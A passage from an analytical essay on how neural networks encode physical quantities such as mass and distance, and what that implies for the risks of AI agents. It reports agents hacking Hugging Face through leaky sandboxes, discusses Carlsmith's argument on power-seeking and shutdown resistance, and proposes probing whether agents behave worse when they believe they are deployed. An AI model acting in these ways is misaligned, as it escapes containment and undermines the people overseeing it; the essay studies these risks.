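A model that predicts the position r₃ from r₁ and r₂ has all three positions, so a linear probe can combine them into the two components of the force, whether or not the model computes a force to make its prediction. The high score for the force's strength is more informative, because strength is not a linear combination of positions.

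The short context also works only because every orbit in these experiments had the same central mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the star, so limiting the model to two positions would remove information it needs. A planet can have the same position and velocity around a light star and a heavy one, and only a third position shows how strongly the star pulls.

None of these orbit experiments altered an encoded force to see whether the predicted path would change accordingly. Researchers have run a similar test on a simpler system. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on the motion of oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The researchers found that it encoded the matrix that converts the current position and velocity into the next ones. When they edited this encoded matrix, the model's predictions shifted in the direction the formula requires.

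This is better evidence of use than a probe score, but it would not show that a network represents the weight's mass. The acceleration of a weight on a spring is −(k/m)x, where k is the spring's stiffness, m is the weight's mass and x is its distance from rest. Only the ratio of stiffness to mass matters, so 1 kilogram on one spring moves like 2 kilograms on a spring twice as stiff.

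## What these findings say about agents and their risks

Some AI systems now make plans and act on them, and people disagree about what world models imply for the risks. One argument is that a network that represents physical magnitudes has a world model, that a world model enables planning, and that planning makes a system dangerous. Another is that networks lack grounded world models, so fears about agents are overstated. A third view is that the risk depends on what a system can do and tends to do, regardless of how it stores what it knows.

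### From magnitudes to plans

The argument from magnitudes to danger starts with Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that language models have the basic ingredients of a world model. It ends with Carlsmith's concern, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans based on models of the world. These models must also be accurate enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, which he calls strategic awareness. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system of this kind with the wrong objective would have a reason to seek it. Unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, it might also resist people's attempts to undo the damage.

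Physical magnitudes play almost no part in Carlsmith's account. To be strategically aware, a system must be able to work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Self-driving cars constantly track distances and speeds, but Carlsmith thinks they fail this condition, though he had not looked into them closely. Encoding depth, speed and mass accurately is neither necessary nor sufficient for strategic awareness.

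The fact that a network encodes a magnitude is also weak evidence that it can plan, because a planner needs to predict what its actions will do. In PokeWorld, a probe read drag almost perfectly from a network that wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now heads AMI Labs, which builds world models. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he said that systems with a mental model of the world will be able to predict the consequences of their actions and plan towards an objective. But his slides from April 2026, which the French Tech Journal (2026) published, describe agents built on world models as "controllable and safe".

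LeCun told TIME in 2024 that it is a fallacy to think an intelligent system will want to take control, since the desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence. This doesn't answer Carlsmith's argument, which concerns systems that seek power as a means to other goals. LeCun's other reason, that people will set the systems' goals, is more relevant, because Carlsmith doubts that they can do so reliably. Probing a network for mass or distance can't settle that disagreement.

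### Missing world models and opposite conclusions

LeCun also doubts that today's agents have adequate world models. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and said that almost no agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. According to The Decoder, he considers doomsday scenarios exaggerated because language models cannot truly plan and the danger arises only if systems become autonomous.

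LeCun gives a different reason when he discusses actual incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing what people had asked them to, and that the sandboxes meant to isolate them were leaky.

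If he is right, the fault lay in the containment and the incident is not evidence of power-seeking. But the incident still shows that agents can do harm without the grounded physical world model he says they lack. An agent needs to know about software, networks and passwords to break into a company's computers, but it doesn't need to predict how far a box will slide.

Gary Marcus shares LeCun's doubts about world models but draws the opposite conclusion about risk. Objecting to the Llama-2 map, he argued that safety won't come from systems that work inconsistently, rely on correlations and lack structured knowledge that people can inspect. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that he wouldn't entrust global infrastructure or humanity's future to an AI that can't do arithmetic.

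The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different risks. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions badly is less able to carry out a long hostile plan, but more likely to cause an accident if someone puts it in charge of a power grid.

*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that human world models are messy patterns of thought that only approximate the formal ideal. If so, finding messy patterns in a network is not enough to show that it can't plan.

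Recent evidence supports LeCun's doubts about models' understanding of the physical world better than his doubts about their ability to plan. In CueClash, models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 often misjudged whether an object would fit through a gap. But Forlini describes the agents that hacked Hugging Face as acting autonomously, which they probably could not have done without some ability to plan, whatever a probe found in their activations.

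### What a capable agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. In their framework, an agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see in full. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change.

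A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ, meaning that its chance of achieving any given goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof derives these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a box topples it with probability 0.3, and that the agent can always set it upright again. The agent's goal is to push the box 50 times and topple it either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 14 and "at most k" from 15 onwards. Anyone watching can therefore estimate the probability as 15/50 = 0.3.

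In general, the error in the estimated probability P̂ of moving from one state to another satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. Each push counts as two sub-goals, one for the push and one for its outcome, and the first action adds one more, so n is 101 in the example. If the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/90) ≈ 0.07. It would be at most 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.02 for n = 1,001.

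The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a push breaks the box once in 1,000 times, the formula for n = 101 allows an error of about 0.005, five times the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still have learned nothing about a rare disaster. The theorem is also not useful for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices place no limits on what the probabilities could be, even if it always chooses perfectly.

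Real agents don't meet all these conditions, but the result doesn't seem to depend on all of them. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can see only in part. The second extension matters for physical magnitudes because an agent cannot see mass or friction directly.

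The theorem concerns a capable agent's choices, so it does not imply that the agent has a linear code for mass. Any internal arrangement that produces those choices satisfies the theorem, including a table with a separate entry for every object. The theorem also guarantees only the probabilities of outcomes. If two boxes with different masses and friction coefficients slide equally far in every situation the agent meets, the agent can predict the slides without separating mass from friction.

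Richens and colleagues similarly distinguish their predictive model from the encoded states that researchers such as Gurnee and Tegmark look for, and they say the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

The theorem supports judging agents by what they can do. If an agent succeeds at a wide range of long tasks, it must have learned something about how its environment responds to its actions, even if every linear probe fails to detect it. Real software tasks do not meet the theorem's formal conditions, but success at a wide range of them still suggests that the agent has learned this. The theorem also partly supports LeCun, because an agent without an accurate model of the physical world cannot be reliable at a wide range of long physical tasks. Richens and colleagues also see a possible safety benefit, because people could extract a more accurate model from a more capable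 agent and use it to check the agent's plans.

### A robot arm with two rulers

Robots are a better place than chatbots to look for magnitudes that affect actions. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (October 2026) examines MolmoBot, a network that controls a robot arm. One part receives an instruction and camera images. A second part, the action expert, also receives the arm's joint positions and produces the movements.

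In simulated houses left out of training, the researchers could read the positions of the gripper and the target object from the image-reading part, with R² values of 0.92 and 0.75 respectively. They then trained separate probes for distances to the target below 15 centimetres and from 15 to 70 centimetres. Typical errors were about 1.3 centimetres in the near range and 3.6 centimetres in the far range.

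The network encodes near and far distances along different directions. Erasing 32 directions for far distances cut the R² for far distances from 0.84 to nearly zero, but left the R² for near distances at 0.71. Erasing the directions for near distances mainly reduced the R² for near distances. The researchers describe the far code as a coarse ruler for approaching an object and the near code as a fine ruler for grasping it.

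They also report a cosine of 0.04 between the near and far directions, which would make them almost perpendicular. That figure is noisy, since two copies of the same probe, fitted to different halves of the data, had a cosine of only about 0.23. Dividing 0.04 by 0.23 roughly corrects for this noise and gives 0.17, or an angle of about 80 degrees, so the directions still look largely separate. The researchers attribute the split to the limited numerical precision of the activations. Different visual cues could also produce it, for example if the network uses the gap between gripper and object at a distance and the fingers hiding the object close up.

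A similar split appeared in MolmoBot and two other networks on recordings from real robots, with distance to the eventual grasp point as a proxy for distance to the target. Although distance is a single number, a researcher looking for one direction that encodes it would have missed part of this code.

When the researchers edited the encoded wrist angle, the wrist turned the opposite way. If an edit makes the network represent the wrist as 20 degrees too far clockwise, the network corrects by turning it anticlockwise. When they kept the edit in place, the wrist turned back by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle. Someone who steers a robot by editing an encoded magnitude therefore has to know whether it describes the robot's current state or its next movement. The researchers did not test whether editing the encoded distance changes the arm's movements.

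The study also found a hazard that no distance probe would have revealed. MolmoBot doesn't receive its previous actions, so it has to infer from the arm's motion which stage of the task it has reached. When the researchers froze the arm while it was placing an object, the share of steps in which the model commanded the gripper to stay closed fell by 68 percentage points. An emergency pause could make a robot drop what it is holding.

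### Distances from a tool

An agent can also get a magnitude from outside its own network. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model, tools that find objects in three dimensions and calculate the distances between them. The model only had to call the right tools in the right order.

They scored each answer by the share it met of ten tolerances, from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent. An estimate 12 per cent off meets eight of the ten and scores 0.8. On distances in videos of rooms, the model scored 0.29 without seeing the pictures, 0.46 with them and 0.74 with the tools. Its accuracy in telling which direction an object lies in rose from 26 per cent, slightly below chance, to 73 per cent.

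The improvement depends on the object detector. Three weaker detectors lowered the distance score to between 0.26 and 0.32. Even the best detector raised the size score only from 0.58 to 0.61, because it often got an object's longest side wrong. With perfect detections, the model scored 0.94 for distance and 0.97 for size.

Part of the gain may come from the set-up. Grange and Glantz used the true positions of the objects to choose the clearest one or two frames for the tools, while the unaided model had to search through 16. A robot in an unfamiliar building would not have those positions to choose frames with.

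Still, a low probe score is weak evidence about the abilities of an agent that can measure things with tools. The number it needs may appear in the model's activations only after a tool returns it, or not at all. In this experiment, the host program kept the coordinates and did the arithmetic, while the model passed along only object names. Anyone assessing the agent has to test the whole system, including its tools.

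### Software and physical risks

An agent that copies private files, deceives a customer or disables a security check needs to predict how computers and people will respond. These predictions don't require the mass of any object, so studies of how networks encode mass are of almost no use for understanding such risks. An agent that needs a physical quantity for software work can usually look it up or calculate it.

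In robotics, a wrong magnitude can cause harm directly. A robot of mass m that moves at speed v and brakes with force F stops after

d = mv² / (2F)

Better knowledge of mass can make a robot safer. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking with 100 newtons needs 25 centimetres to stop. With a 50-kilogram load it needs 50 centimetres, so if its forecasts leave out the load, it will hit a person standing 40 centimetres away.

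The same knowledge would also make a robot more useful to someone who wants to do harm with it, so the effect on risk depends on whether the main worry is accidents or deliberate harm. In Carlsmith's terms, a robot that misjudges its stopping distance causes passive damage, which people can limit by switching it off. Both kinds of risk are present when a software agent controls physical equipment, for example in a warehouse or a chemical plant.

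### How much a probe result should change an estimate

Carlsmith's figures limit how much any evidence about world models can matter to his argument. In 2021, he gave a 65 per cent chance that systems with all three of his properties would be feasible by 2070, and about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from them by then. (He later raised the second figure to more than 10 per cent.) The 5 per cent is a product of conditional probabilities, with 65 per cent as the first factor. If a probe proved beyond doubt that such systems are feasible and changed nothing else, the product would rise to 5/0.65 = 7.7 per cent, but reading an elephant's weight from a network comes nowhere near proving that.

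How far a probe result should change an estimate of a system's ability depends on how much more often that result occurs in capable systems than in incapable ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a robot's network can plan long physical tasks reliably. If probes can read distance in 90 per cent of networks that can do this and in 85 per cent of those that can't, a successful probe raises the estimate from 10 per cent to 10.5. A failed probe lowers it to about 7 per cent, though the drop is smaller if the robot has measuring tools. These percentages are illustrative, but the small gap between 90 and 85 is realistic, since probes can read many magnitudes from static word vectors, raw pixels and even untrained networks.

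An intervention can justify a larger change in the estimated probability that a network is capable. Suppose that editing an encoded mass changes the answers about bridges, trucks and see-saws by the right amounts in 50 per cent of capable networks but only 10 per cent of the others. If a network showed this effect, the probability that it is capable would rise from 10 per cent to 36 per cent. This would still not tell us how likely the system is to do harm.

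| Result | Risk of deliberate harm | Risk of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads mass or distance | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| A linear probe fails | Little change; almost none if the agent has tools | Little change until someone tests its actions |
| One edit has the right effects across many tasks | Moderately higher for physical tasks, unchanged for software | Lower |
| Forecasts change the wrong way with mass or drag | Slightly lower for physical tasks | Much higher wherever the robot relies on them |
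| The activations hold an answer that the model fails to give | Higher, because a little training may bring it out | Higher until training fixes it |

The last row describes a case where a probe can add to an ordinary test. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models studied by Yuchi and colleagues much better at comparing written numbers, so someone who had relied on the models' original answers would have underestimated what they could soon do.

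Probes for other variables could matter more to Carlsmith's argument than any probe for mass. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's strategic awareness with the claim that some systems will have what it calls situational awareness, meaning they will know that they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. If researchers found where an agent encodes whether it is in training, and the agent behaved worse when they edited that code to represent being in use, they should substantially raise their estimate of the risk of deliberate harm, even if the agent could not tell heavy objects from light ones.
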